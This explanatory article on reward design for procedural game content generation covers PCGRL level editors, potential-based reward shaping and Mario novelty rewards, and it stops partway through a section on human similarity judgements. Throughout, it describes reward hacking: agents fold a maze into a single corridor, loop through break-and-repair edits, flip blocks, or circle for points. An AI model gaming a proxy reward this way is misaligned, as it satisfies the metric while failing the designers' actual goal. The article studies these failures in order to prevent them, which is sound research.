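# Reward functions for game quality: how fun is turned into a number, and how agents exploit it

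## Why a game's quality has no ready-made reward

Procedural content generation is the creation of game content by an algorithm. "Content" covers almost everything that shapes play, including levels, maps, quests, weapons and even the rules. *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2011) excludes only the game engine and the behaviour of computer-controlled characters. As early as 1984, the space-trading game *Elite* fitted hundreds of star systems into a few tens of kilobytes by storing each planet as a handful of numbers and expanding them when needed.

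Many content generators follow fixed rules and never evaluate their output. *The Quest for Content* (Zamorano, Cetina and Sarro, 2023), a survey of 118 articles, distinguishes these from methods that learn from existing content and from search-based methods, which score each candidate with a formula and try to raise the score. Reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, also depends on a score. AI agents can now write whole playable games from a short instruction, but *PlayCraft* (Cheng, 2026) points out that a playable game is not necessarily engaging. An agent meant to improve its games needs a number that goes up when they get better.

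### A program that edits a maze

In *PCGRL*, Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues (2020) trained programs to design levels by changing a few tiles at a time. A simplified version of their maze task introduces the vocabulary.

Suppose a program designs mazes on a square grid where every tile is either wall or floor, with an entrance in one corner and an exit in the opposite one. The program starts from a random grid and flips one tile at a time. The current grid is the *state*, and flipping a particular tile is an *action*. After each action, the program receives a single number called a *reward*. Here, the reward is the change in the number of steps on the shortest route from entrance to exit, positive if the route grew and negative if it shrank. A maze with no route counts as having length zero. The *policy* is the program's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible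 flip for every possible grid.

Suppose the shortest route is 8 steps long at the start, and three edits change it to 10, 10 and 14. The rewards are 2, 0 and 4. Their sum, 6, is the *return*, and the aim of training is a policy with the highest possible return on average. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

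With γ = 0.9, the return is 2 + 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 5.24. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts. That would be a poor way to build mazes, because the second edit had a reward of 0 but may have placed the wall that let the third edit force a long detour. A program trained with γ close to 1 can learn to place such walls.

Training repeats this process many times and shifts the policy towards actions that led to high returns. It includes no examples of good mazes, so everything the program learns about mazes comes from the reward.

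### Playing a game and designing one

A *player agent* is a program that plays a game, either to win it or to test it for a designer. The agent's reward usually comes with the game. Most games keep a score, as Khalifa and colleagues note, and a chess program can receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. People agree on these results because the rules of chess define them.

A *designer agent* creates or changes a game, a level or a set of rules, and is rewarded for the result. The rules of chess determine who won a match, but not how good a game chess is. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* that victory or reward can measure a player, while the criteria for evaluating a game are less precise.

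Togelius and colleagues call the design of such a measure "ill-posed", since someone must decide what to optimise before anyone can formalise it. The maze editor above already contains both decisions. It optimises the length of the shortest route, but another designer could have counted junctions or dead ends.

Aiming for fun doesn't settle what to reward either. *The search-based approach*, a textbook chapter by Togelius and Shaker, describes fun as not well defined and hard to measure. Some researchers have computed it from how people play, such as their average speed on a racing track. Others have asked players directly, and others have looked for stretches of high and low challenge that alternate in a set pattern. There is no reason to expect these methods to rank the same levels in the same order.

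### What people mean by a good game

Here, game quality means how good a game is for its intended players. Claims about it tend to conflate three things: that the game works, that its rules are well structured, and that people enjoy it.

A maze is *playable* if a route leads from the entrance to the exit. A program can check this by spreading outwards from the entrance until it reaches the exit or has no new tiles to visit. On a 14 by 14 grid, it visits at most 196 tiles and always gives the correct answer. How much playability matters depends on the content. A dungeon that nobody can cross ruins a game if players must cross it. The shooter *Borderlands*, however, generates many useless weapons, and sorting through them is part of the play.

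Structural qualities such as balance and depth take more work to measure. In a race version of the maze, two players enter at opposite corners and look for a treasure inside. The race has *balance* if both sides have an equal chance of winning, and *depth* if better play reliably brings better results. If each side's shortest route is 12 steps long, the race is even for players who know the way. But if one route passes six false turnings and the other passes none, players who have to explore will lose more often from the side with the false turnings. Balance therefore depends on the players, so a designer has to choose them before computing anything. The designer then needs many *playouts*, which are complete simulated games. With evenly matched sides, a win rate estimated from 10 playouts has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 playouts still has a standard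 error of 5 points.

A playout doesn't show whether a person would enjoy the game. A winding maze may delight a child and bore the parent, and it may be less fun for both on a second visit, when they know the way. Evidence of enjoyment has to come from people at some point, but collecting it is slow and expensive, and people disagree with one another.

Collins and colleagues distinguish questions that are hard to *compute* from questions that are hard to *quantify*. Whether a game is cooperative or competitive is usually neither. The expected result of a game is hard to compute because it depends on many possible lines of play, but the question is fairly clear once someone has said what counts as reasonable play. Whether the game is fun may be hard in both ways. More computer time will improve an estimate of balance for a given pair of players, but someone still has to decide what counts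 as fun.

A game that succeeds in one sense may fail in another. Noughts and crosses works perfectly, but it ends in a draw under good play and most adults are tired of it. Children ask to play snakes and ladders again, even though it has no depth because it offers no decisions.

Players' perceptions can differ from measurements even for balance, the most measurable part of structure. Rupp, Puddu and colleagues (2024), in *It might be balanced, but is it actually good?*, collected 71 responses from people who played small survival levels before and after an algorithm changed how often each of two scripted players won. Where the algorithm had evened out the wins, people's perceptions mostly moved in the intended direction. In one level, though, they rated the opponent's food supply as about right before the balancing and too small after it. Only 12 to 23 people played each level, so the details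 should be treated with caution. There is less doubt about the likely reason for such gaps, which is that the scripted players repeated one greedy strategy, while people learn and change theirs.

### Substitutes for quality, and what goes wrong with them

Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that game quality is subjective and hard to quantify, but note that automatic design still needs a computable objective. Their system, *GAVEL*, evolves board games. It first checks that a game's code is valid, then that someone can make moves in it, and only then measures properties such as balance and depth. The resulting score is a *proxy reward*, a computable number used in place of the quality the designer cares about. Cheng's proxy is a player agent's improvement over repeated attempts, which stands for a person's growing mastery. This assumes, as Cheng states, that the agent's learning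 resembles human learning.

Every proxy tracks quality better for some designs than for others. Route length is a reasonable guide among random grids, where a very short route often means there is hardly a maze at all. So at first, a program that lengthens the route probably makes better mazes. If it continues, it may fold a single corridor back and forth until it fills the grid, which is one good way to get an extremely long route. Such a maze scores close to the maximum for route length, but it is worthless because it has no junctions and the player walks for a long time without ever making a choice.

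This is *reward hacking*, which means gaining a high proxy reward without achieving the outcome it was meant to stand for. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the same thing specification gaming in their article *Specification gaming*. In one of their examples, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over instead. They attribute such behaviour to the specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and warn that a better algorithm can make things worse because it may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. Player agents can also do this, since a game's score can be a poor proxy. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent circled for points instead of finishing the race.

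*Over-optimisation* is the more gradual version, in which the proxy keeps rising after true quality has levelled off or begun to fall. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on monetary policy. It says that a statistic that used to be a good guide tends to stop being one when people start using it as a target. For example, route length is a better guide to a maze's quality when the designer wasn't thinking about route length.

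Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the danger precise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy π. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Route length is a hackable reward because it can score a generator of folded corridors above a generator of branching mazes, even though the mazes are better. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but harmless, because choosing rooms with a higher score never leaves the owner with less value. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores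 cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

If policies may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities, then every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. But this definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, and training may never come near that pair.

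*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. It starts from a *base policy*, some ordinary way of acting such as a human designer's habits, and allows the proxy to be badly wrong about situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. Reward hacking happens when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In the maze example, a human designer would hardly ever draw folded corridors, so the designer's mazes don't show that route length is a bad measure of quality for them, and a program that maximises route length produces them. Hacking is harder to detect in games because the true reward includes people's enjoyment, and nobody can see a loss of enjoyment by looking at the proxy.

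### One good game, or a policy that makes many

Much of the work on measuring game quality comes from search, not reinforcement learning. A simple evolutionary search might score 100 mazes, replace the worst 50 with randomly altered copies of the rest, and repeat. This produces one good maze or a set of them, while reinforcement learning produces a policy that turns each new random grid into a new maze. Khalifa and colleagues describe this as searching the space of policies that generate content instead of the space of content. They trained each model for 100 million steps, after which it could produce levels without further search. They also limited how many tiles the model could change, because a model that could redraw everything would converge on a single best level and ignore the starting grid.

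Any score $f$ for a finished maze can also be turned into a reward by giving a designer agent $f(\text{grid after the edit}) - f(\text{grid before it})$ at every step. Without a discount, these differences add up to the total improvement in $f$. The maze editor's reward has this form, with route length as $f$. A measure invented for search can therefore train a policy, and evidence that it misjudges games counts against it in both uses.

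Togelius and colleagues distinguish direct measures, which are computed from the content itself (such as the number of paths to a maze's exit), from simulation-based measures, which use an artificial player, and interactive measures, which draw on people as they play. A search over a few hundred candidates can use slow measures. GAVEL gives its simulated players a quarter of a second per move and up to 50 moves each, so ten playouts of a two-player game can take about four minutes. Training for 100 million steps requires much faster measures, since even one second of human attention per step would add up to more than three years without a break.

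A flawed score also does more harm when it is used to train a policy than when it guides a search. If a search exploits the flaw, the designer gets a bad maze and can throw it away. A policy trained on the same score learns to exploit the flaw, so it will keep producing mazes with the same problem.

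## Rewarding levels for meeting stated requirements

A designer who can't define fun can usually list what a level must contain. A dungeon, for instance, needs a key, a door and a way to reach both. A program can check such a list in a fraction of a second, often without playing the game, so the check can serve as a proxy reward for a designer agent.

This approach began with PCGRL (procedural content generation via reinforcement learning), and later systems keep its basic reward. For example, *Multi-Objective Instruction-Aware Representation Learning in Procedural Content Generation RL* (2025) computes each step's reward from the change in a measured feature, such as the length of the longest route or the number of bats in a dungeon.

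### How PCGRL trains a level designer

The earlier maze editor is a simplified version of PCGRL. In PCGRL, each episode (one attempt at one level) also starts from a random grid, but some tiles are much more likely than others, and the tile marking the player's position is rare. Each edit earns a positive reward if it moves the level closer to a stated goal and a negative reward if it moves the level further away. The episode ends when the level meets the goal or the agent has used up its allowed changes.

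Khalifa and colleagues tried three ways of deciding which tile to consider next, which they call representations. In the *narrow* representation, the system picks a tile, and the agent can only replace it or leave it alone. In the *turtle* representation, named after the drawing cursor in the programming language Logo, the agent sits on a tile and can either change it or move to a neighbouring one. In the *wide* representation, the agent can change any tile to any kind. In a 14 by 14 maze with two kinds of tile, the agent has 3 possible actions per step in the narrow representation, 6 in the turtle and 392 in the wide.

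The three design tasks were a plain maze, a simplified dungeon from *The Legend of Zelda*, and a level of the puzzle game *Sokoban*. In the *Zelda* dungeon, the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. In *Sokoban*, the player must push crates onto marked targets without getting them stuck against a wall.

| Task | What the level must contain | How long it must be |
|---|---|---|
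| Maze | Floor tiles that all connect | The longest route must grow by at least 20 steps |
| Zelda | One player, one key and one door, with no enemy within 3 tiles of the player | At least 16 steps from player to key to door |
| Sokoban | One player and as many crates as targets, all within reach | At least 18 steps to solve |

In the maze task, the "longest route" means the longest of the shortest routes between all pairs of floor tiles. The definition uses shortest routes because a player could otherwise make any route longer by walking in circles.

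Khalifa and colleagues trained three models for each combination of task and representation, then tested each model on 40 new random grids. An agent that edited at random never met any of the goals. In the maze task, all three representations did well once the agents could change enough tiles, and 40% of the grid was always enough. In the Zelda task, the narrow representation did worse. Its dungeons were mostly sound, but their routes stayed under 16 steps. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that an agent that can't choose the next tile has to wait too long for the one it needs. They also note that these models were still improving when training stopped.

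The representations also produced different-looking mazes from the same starting grid. Turtle agents tended to work in a spiral, wide agents stayed closest to the original pattern, and narrow agents gave the most varied results. The reward contained no term for style, so the editing tool determined it. Some other part of the system will determine anything that a list of requirements omits.

### Charging for losses

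PCGRL's negative rewards prevent a failure known since the 1990s. In lecture slides on reward design, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, because it earned rewards on half of each circle and lost nothing on the other half.

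An agent that edits mazes can also earn points without improving the maze if the system rewards gains and ignores losses. Suppose the longest route is 20 steps. The agent removes a wall, which opens a short cut and reduces the route to 12, and then puts the wall back. If the reward is the change in length, the two edits earn −8 and +8, which sum to 0. If the system ignores losses, they earn 0 and +8, so the agent gains 8 points for an unchanged maze and can repeat the process. Five rounds earn 40 points, more than the 34 it would earn by lengthening the route from 20 steps to 54.

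The general rule comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which in the maze is the length of the longest route. Let the reward for each step be the change in potential. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

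Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The agent's total depends only on where it started and where it ended, and a loop that returns to the same maze adds nothing. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with moving through a force field such as gravity, where the potential energy needed depends on the two end points and not on the path.

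When later rewards carry a discount γ, the potential of the new state needs one too:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The total is then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. With γ = 0.9, removing the wall earns 0.9 × 12 − 20 = −9.2, and restoring it earns 0.9 × 20 − 12 = 6. The second reward comes a step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the loop totals −9.2 + 5.4 = −3.8. An agent that leaves the maze alone for two steps earns 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 each time, which after discounting also totals −2 − 1.8 = −3.8. The loop therefore has no advantage over leaving the maze alone, even though restoring the wall earns a positive reward.

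A discount alone doesn't remove the incentive to loop. If the agent isn't penalized for breaking a wall and γ is 0.99, it can still earn a discounted total of about 398 points by breaking and mending that wall forever.

Some systems use plain differences even when they discount later rewards. In *Learning Controllable Content Generators* (Earle, Edwards and colleagues, 2021), for example, the reward is the level's old distance from a target minus its new distance. If the target is a route of 30 steps, an edit that takes the route from 22 to 26 gets a reward of 4, and one that overshoots from 26 to 36 loses 2. Leaving out γ gives the agent a mild preference for early improvements. The agent still can't gain by looping, because reaching a good level and keeping it always earns at least as much reward as breaking and repairing it.

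Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem concerns a slightly different practice called *reward shaping*, in which a task already has a reward, such as 100 points for reaching a goal, and a researcher adds smaller rewards to guide the learner. If the extra rewards have the form of $F$, they never change which policies are best. In an endless task with a discount below 1 and a bounded potential, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the researcher knows more about the task.

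In its classical form, the theorem requires the potential to stay fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In tasks that end, the final state must also have a potential of zero. Otherwise, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the leftover term can change which policy is best.

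PCGRL breaks the second condition on purpose. Its designer agent has no other reward, so it can increase its return only by raising the potential of the finished level. If that potential were always zero, every policy would have the same return and the agent would have nothing to learn. PCGRL therefore keeps the protection against loops but loses the guarantee that the potential is harmless, so if $\Phi$ ranks levels badly, the policy will learn to make bad levels.

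Some reward functions still reward progress without penalizing its loss. In *PCGRL for Complex Platformers*, Wu (2026) trained an agent to build levels where a character has to jump between platforms. Wu divided each level into vertical strips and gave the agent a bonus whenever an edit made another strip reachable, with larger bonuses for strips further along. There was no penalty when a strip became unreachable again. In principle, the agent could therefore remove a platform near the start, cutting off everything beyond it, then put the platform back and collect those bonuses again. It would also have a reason not to finish the level, since finishing ends the episode.

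Wu reports no such behaviour, and the trained agents completed levels at high rates. Whether the loop would earn more than finishing levels depends on how large the bonuses are compared with the reward for a finished level. The bonus was clearly useful, because without it training broke down once the agent had to build long levels by itself. Subtracting each strip's bonus when the strip is lost would close the loophole by making the reward a change in potential, and the agent would still get feedback on its progress at every edit. A similar loop is possible for agents that play games. In the strategy game *StarCraft*, shields regenerate, so an agent that is rewarded for damage but not penalised for recovery could collect reward by damaging the same shields repeatedly.

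### The same maze every time

Even a reward without loops can produce a useless generator. Suppose a policy is rewarded for making the route through a 10 by 10 maze as long as possible. Khalifa and colleagues put the maximum at 54. For example, a zigzag of five ten-tile corridors, joined at alternate ends by four single tiles, uses 54 floor tiles. Few layouts come near the maximum. Once the policy has learned one of them, it can erase every random starting grid and draw that layout again, because the reward doesn't encourage variety.

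That defeats the purpose of training a policy, since a search can find a single excellent maze more cheaply.

PCGRL counters this in two ways, the first of which is to set thresholds. The maze task requires a route at least 20 steps longer than the original, and the episode ends once the agent achieves this. A vast number of mazes meet this requirement. The threshold also keeps the agent away from extreme route lengths, where mazes turn into one long folded corridor. However, the agent has no incentive to improve a level beyond the threshold.

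The other is the limit on changes. During training, the agent could change only 20% of the tiles, or 39 of the 196 in a 14 by 14 maze. If half the tiles in a random grid are walls, any fixed layout will differ from it in about 98 places, far more than the agent could change.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the limit on changes after training, the agents still changed only 16% to 39% of the tiles on average, depending on the task and representation. However, an agent trained with a tight limit learns to take quick gains and may miss a better level that needs more work. Khalifa and colleagues compare this effect to discounting future rewards.

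It also gives a human designer little control, because the variety comes from the random starting grid. To let a person steer the generator, Earle, Edwards and colleagues sampled a new target at the start of each training episode, such as a route length between 0 and 112, and told the agent whether to raise or lower the current value. A policy that always draws the same maze does badly because that maze misses most targets.

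Earle, Jiang and Togelius (2024), in *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators*, made memorising harder in two more ways. They placed important tiles, such as the player and the door, at random and prevented the agent from moving them, and they varied the shape of the map. Models trained on a single shape mostly failed on others.

Changing the map's shape at test time can also reveal how much an agent has memorised. In *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Earle, Jiang and colleagues (2025) again asked for the longest possible route, this time with up to three agents editing one maze together. They trained on 16 by 16 grids and tested on rectangles of random shape, where a memorised maze would fit poorly or not at all. On rectangles up to 32 tiles wide, one agent earned an average of 68 points per episode and three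 agents earned 88. Part of that gap comes from the extra edits that three agents can make in the same number of steps, but teams still did better on large maps of unfamiliar shape when the number of edits was equal.

Wu's platform levels show that the problem persists. After training, the policy produced one monotonous path when it always chose its most probable action. Wu notes that the rewards can favour a plain staircase, the easiest structure to climb with a fixed jump. Wu therefore chose actions more randomly when generating levels and discarded the levels that nobody could complete. This gave more varied levels but took extra computing for every level discarded. It also did not fix the reward, which still favours the staircase.

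### Solvable, but too easy

The Sokoban results show that meeting a list of requirements doesn't guarantee a good puzzle. When the agents could change any number of tiles, 86.7% of levels from the narrow representation were solvable, as were 88.3% from turtle and 67.5% from wide. Far fewer met the full goal, because most were too easy and could be solved in under 18 steps.

Part of the cause is how PCGRL checks whether a level can be solved. It runs a solver, a program that searches through possible sequences of moves, but stops the search after about 5,000 positions. Khalifa and colleagues kept this limit low for speed, and they suggest that a stronger solver and longer training would help. If the solver reaches the limit on an excellent but hard puzzle, the designer agent gets no credit for solvability, just as it would for an impossible level. Training therefore favours puzzles that are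 easy for the solver.

A stronger solver would fix that error, but solution length would still be only a rough guide to difficulty, because extra steps don't necessarily take more thought. In the 2021 experiments, Earle and colleagues asked for Sokoban levels with longer and longer solutions. Most of the resulting levels used a single crate and made the player walk back and forth through narrow corridors to get behind it. The generator shifted to several crates only when the number of crates was also a target.

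In the same experiments, an agent asked for a maze with many separate regions covered part of the grid with a checkerboard of walls and floor. Tiles connect only along their sides, so each floor tile in a checkerboard is a separate region. The region count was correct, but a player in one of those regions couldn't move. In the city-building game *SimCity*, an agent that had to reach a large population packed homes around one power plant, with no shops or industry. It also put disconnected pieces of road beside the homes because adjacent roads raised the density.

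A designer can rule out each of these results by adding a requirement, but has to think of that requirement first. Earle, Jiang and Togelius suggest that the difficulty of designing good rewards may be one reason few people had adopted PCGRL. Some researchers now have language models write the rewards, as in *PCGRLLM* (2025).

Earle and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that if the requirements are simple enough to state as strict rules, a constraint solver, which needs no reward, may be a faster way to get satisfactory levels. Their own training took several hours even on fast hardware. Reinforcement learning makes more sense when the requirement depends on the whole level, when there are few existing levels to learn from, and when the finished generator has to work quickly.

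### A Lode Runner generator with a simplified player

*Lode Runner* (1983) is a harder test than a maze. The player collects gold while avoiding enemies, moves along platforms, ladders and ropes, and can't jump. Digging holes in the brick floor opens new paths and traps enemies. In *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators*, Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues (2026) aimed to generate *Lode Runner* levels that both work and look right.

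These aims can conflict. Bhaumik and colleagues observe that a *Super Mario Bros* level with stray floor tiles in the sky looks messy but still works if a path leads to the goal. A reward for playability therefore has no effect on the mess. When they trained PCGRL alone on *Lode Runner*, the levels looked like noise, and 15% passed their playability test.

They combined it with Wave Function Collapse, an algorithm that imitates the local look of an example. The algorithm cuts an existing level into overlapping 3 by 3 patterns and records which patterns can sit next to each other. To build a new level, it goes to the position with the fewest remaining options, picks a pattern, removes every option elsewhere that no longer fits, and repeats. It normally picks patterns according to how common they are in the example. By itself, the algorithm made attractive levels, but they almost never worked.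 Under 2% passed when it was given several similar example levels, and none passed when it was given a single example or very different ones.

In the combined system, Wave Function Collapse determines which patterns are allowed and the designer agent chooses among them, so the agent can't make ugly arrangements and the reward doesn't need to penalize them. The agent is rewarded when more gold becomes reachable and penalized when less does, so it gains nothing by breaking and restoring a path. The reward also encourages levels with at least four pieces of gold. If the agent reaches a position where no pattern fits, the level fails and the agent loses 20 points.

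Bhaumik and colleagues compared 12 versions, training five models for each and generating 100 levels per model. The most successful version learned from three similar levels and ignored patterns that occurred only once, and most of its levels passed the test. Dropping the rare patterns made levels more likely to pass but also more alike. Training on three very different levels increased both variety and failures, though each new level still tended to follow one of the three styles.

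These pass rates depend on what counts as playable. The test uses breadth-first search, which spreads outwards one move at a time, to find all the gold a simulated player can reach from the starting position. To keep the search fast, the simulated player can't dig and the enemies don't move. The search also doesn't account for the order of collecting gold, although some of the original levels can only be completed in one order, and it doesn't detect places where a player would get trapped. Bhaumik and colleagues call the result "perceived playability".

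Only 22.67% of the original *Lode Runner* levels pass the test, presumably because many of them need digging. Digging is the game's most distinctive move, but a designer agent trained with this test as its reward learns to avoid any layout where the player must dig for gold, as Bhaumik and colleagues acknowledge.

In their survey, eighteen participants compared pairs of images and chose, among other things, the level that looked more playable. They didn't favour PCGRL's levels over those from plain Wave Function Collapse, even though many more of PCGRL's passed the test. Only one of the two combined versions in the survey, the one with the highest pass rate, was chosen more often than plain Wave Function Collapse. Bhaumik and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken difficult levels for impossible ones, or accepted levels that almost worked. With so few participants, small differences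 mean little, and nobody played the levels, so the survey can't show whether they were fun.

The simplified test can also score levels too highly. A real player has to get past the enemies, whose number and position strongly affect a level's difficulty. In the simulation, the enemies stand still and don't affect the result, so a level crowded with them can earn the same reward as one with none.

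## Rewarding moderate novelty as a measure of fun

A list of requirements can rule out broken levels, but it doesn't measure fun. Some researchers have tried to do that by turning a theory of fun into a formula. For platform games, they have mostly used game designer Raph Koster's theory, which explains fun as learning patterns.

In the slides of one talk, Koster describes getting bored with a typing game after doing well at it, and quitting another game on the same website, *Bookworm*, because it felt like "fighting the tide". According to Koster, people usually tire of a pattern once they grasp it, and they get frustrated and leave when they meet noise and can't find a pattern. They have fun in between, while they are still working the pattern out. The education blog e-Literate quotes Koster's book on the need to steer between "excessive order and excessive chaos".

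The theory contains no numbers. Koster writes in *Game design is simple, actually* that a problem must be neither obvious nor baffling to the player, which depends on the player's skills, experience and even mood. A "pattern" here is anything a player can learn to predict, such as where a ball will land or what an opponent will do. Learning may not explain all fun. Game Developer, a trade publication, reports that Koster has since asked why people replay games that have little left to teach them.

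### From patterns of play to patterns of tiles

*Experience-Driven PCG via Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Liu and Yannakakis, 2021) turned this theory into a reward for designing levels of *Super Mario Bros*. Its framework, EDRL, combines PCGRL's idea of training a level designer with the older idea of generating content to produce a particular experience. In MarioPuzzle, the Mario version of EDRL, a designer agent builds an endless level one segment at a time.

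Shu and colleagues used small blocks of tiles as the patterns in the formula, and measured novelty by how much the mix of blocks changes from one stretch of level to the next. The measure comes from *Tile Pattern KL-Divergence for Analysing and Evolving Game Levels* (2019), in which Lucas and Volz slid a small window across a level and counted how often each arrangement of tiles appeared. With a 2 by 2 tile window, the first level of *Super Mario Bros* has 90 different patterns. The most common, plain sky, occurs 2,100 times.

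Dividing each count by the total gives the pattern's frequency. If $P(x)$ is the frequency of pattern $x$ in one segment and $Q(x)$ its frequency in another, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the segments is

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two segments have exactly the same pattern frequencies, and it grows as the frequencies become more different. For example, if there are only two patterns, sky and brick, the new segment might be 80% sky and 20% brick, and the old one half and half. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the new segment from the old is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The divergence of the old segment from the new is about 0.22. Because the two directions give different values, Lucas and Volz take a weighted average of them, which is about 0.21 here if both have equal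 weight.

If a pattern is missing from one segment, the formula can divide by zero. Lucas and Volz avoid this by adding a small constant to the frequencies, but the choice of constant affects the result. Suppose a pattern makes up 5% of the new segment and never occurs in the old one. If the old segment's frequency is set to 0.001, the pattern adds about 0.20 to the divergence. If it is set to 0.00001, the pattern adds about 0.43, more than twice as much, even though the level is the same.

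Shu and colleagues define a segment's *diversity*, $D(S)$, as its average divergence from the stretch of level just before it. Their reward for fun is a penalty for leaving a fixed band:

$$F(S)=\begin{cases}-(0.26-D(S))^2 & \text{if } D(S)<0.26\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.26\le D(S)\le 0.94\\ -(D(S)-0.94)^2 & \text{if } D(S)>0.94\end{cases}$$

A segment below the band counts as too familiar, and one above it counts as too strange. Every segment inside the band gets a reward of zero, the maximum.

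### Nintendo's underground levels fail the test

Shu and colleagues took the band from Nintendo's overworld levels, which are set outdoors. They also measured other types of level, and the underground ones averaged 1.11 in diversity. A segment with that value is above the band's upper limit of 0.94, so the penalty is (1.11 − 0.94)², or about 0.029.

All the penalties are small. A segment that exactly repeated what came before would have a diversity of 0 and lose 0.26², or about 0.068. A segment at the underground average loses about 0.029, more than two-fifths as much. The average loss across all underground segments must also be at least 0.029, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the band, so variation among segments can't bring it lower.

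If the formula measured fun, Nintendo's underground levels would be less fun than its overworld levels. Shu and colleagues had no player ratings to support that. A simpler explanation is that the band describes how overworld levels are built. Lucas and Volz had already found that Mario levels form three clusters when compared by KL divergence, matching the overworld, underground and "athletic" types (athletic levels have widely spaced platforms). Levels with such different tile patterns may well differ in how quickly those patterns change. Koster's theory gives no reason to expect one band to suit all three types, or both a beginner and an expert.

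A designer agent trained on this reward will learn to avoid the pace of change found in underground levels.

### How MarioPuzzle trains its designer

The designer agent chooses a short list of numbers, and a neural network trained on Nintendo's levels turns the list into a segment. The network is a *generative adversarial network*, meaning that it was trained to produce segments that a second network, itself trained to tell generated segments from real ones, would classify as real. It sometimes generates broken pipes, which a repair program fixes. A test player then tries to complete the segment, and the agent receives its reward and chooses the next list.

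Because the agent can only add segments, it can't earn reward by breaking and repairing the same part of a level, as an agent that edits tiles might. But it could still repeat itself by alternating between two segments that differ by a moderate amount. Such a level may stay inside the band at every step, though a player would soon know what was coming.

Shu and colleagues therefore added a reward for *historical deviation*, the average divergence between a new segment and the most similar earlier segments. If the average covered all earlier segments, an agent could copy one of twenty, and the other nineteen could keep the average high and hide the copy.

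The third reward is for playability. The test player uses A\*, a search algorithm that runs the game ahead to check where each move would lead. A person can't do that, so the test shows whether a route exists for a player who can predict each jump exactly.

### What the rewards produced

The agent trained only on fun put 87.1% of its segments inside the band, but an agent that chose segments at random put 64.3% there, because the network had learned from real levels and mostly generated moderately varied segments. Training cut the share of segments outside the band by nearly two-thirds, but the resulting levels still looked alike. The random result also makes the underground problem harder to fix, because raising the upper limit to admit underground levels would let more random segments pass and leave the agent even less to learn.

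With all three rewards, an average of 97.4 out of 100 segments were playable. These levels contained extra ground tiles, which left the A\* player fewer gaps to fall into. But gaps create much of the difficulty in *Super Mario Bros*, and the reward for fun can't prevent their loss, since a level's tile patterns can still change moderately as it gains ground.

Three students played the levels, but only so that Shu and colleagues could time them. Timing matters for a generator that has to build the next segment before the player arrives, but it doesn't show whether the students had fun.

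Other researchers have since used the framework. *Online Game Level Generation from Music* (2022) keeps the fun formula as one part of the reward for a generator that fits Mario levels to music. *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (2024) replaces the formula with a reward based on data about players' emotional arousal.

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained player agents on EDRL levels. They tested the agents on 1,000 new levels and counted a level as won if an agent finished it in any of ten attempts. An agent rewarded for reaching the end won 9.1% of them after training on 100 levels and 64.8% after training on 50,000. An agent also rewarded for collecting items improved from 20.2% to 85.5%. The generator can therefore supply enough different levels to teach general skills, at least for levels of its own kind. An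 agent can benefit from training on these levels even if people wouldn't enjoy them.

### Whether people notice the same differences

The reward assumes that a change in tile patterns feels new to a player. In *Not All the Same*, Berns, Volz and colleagues (2024) tested a related assumption with 456 people and levels from *Candy Crush Saga* and *The Legend of Zelda*. They showed each person a level and asked which of two others was more like it. They combined the answers into a map that places similar levels close together, then compared its distances with those from several formulas.

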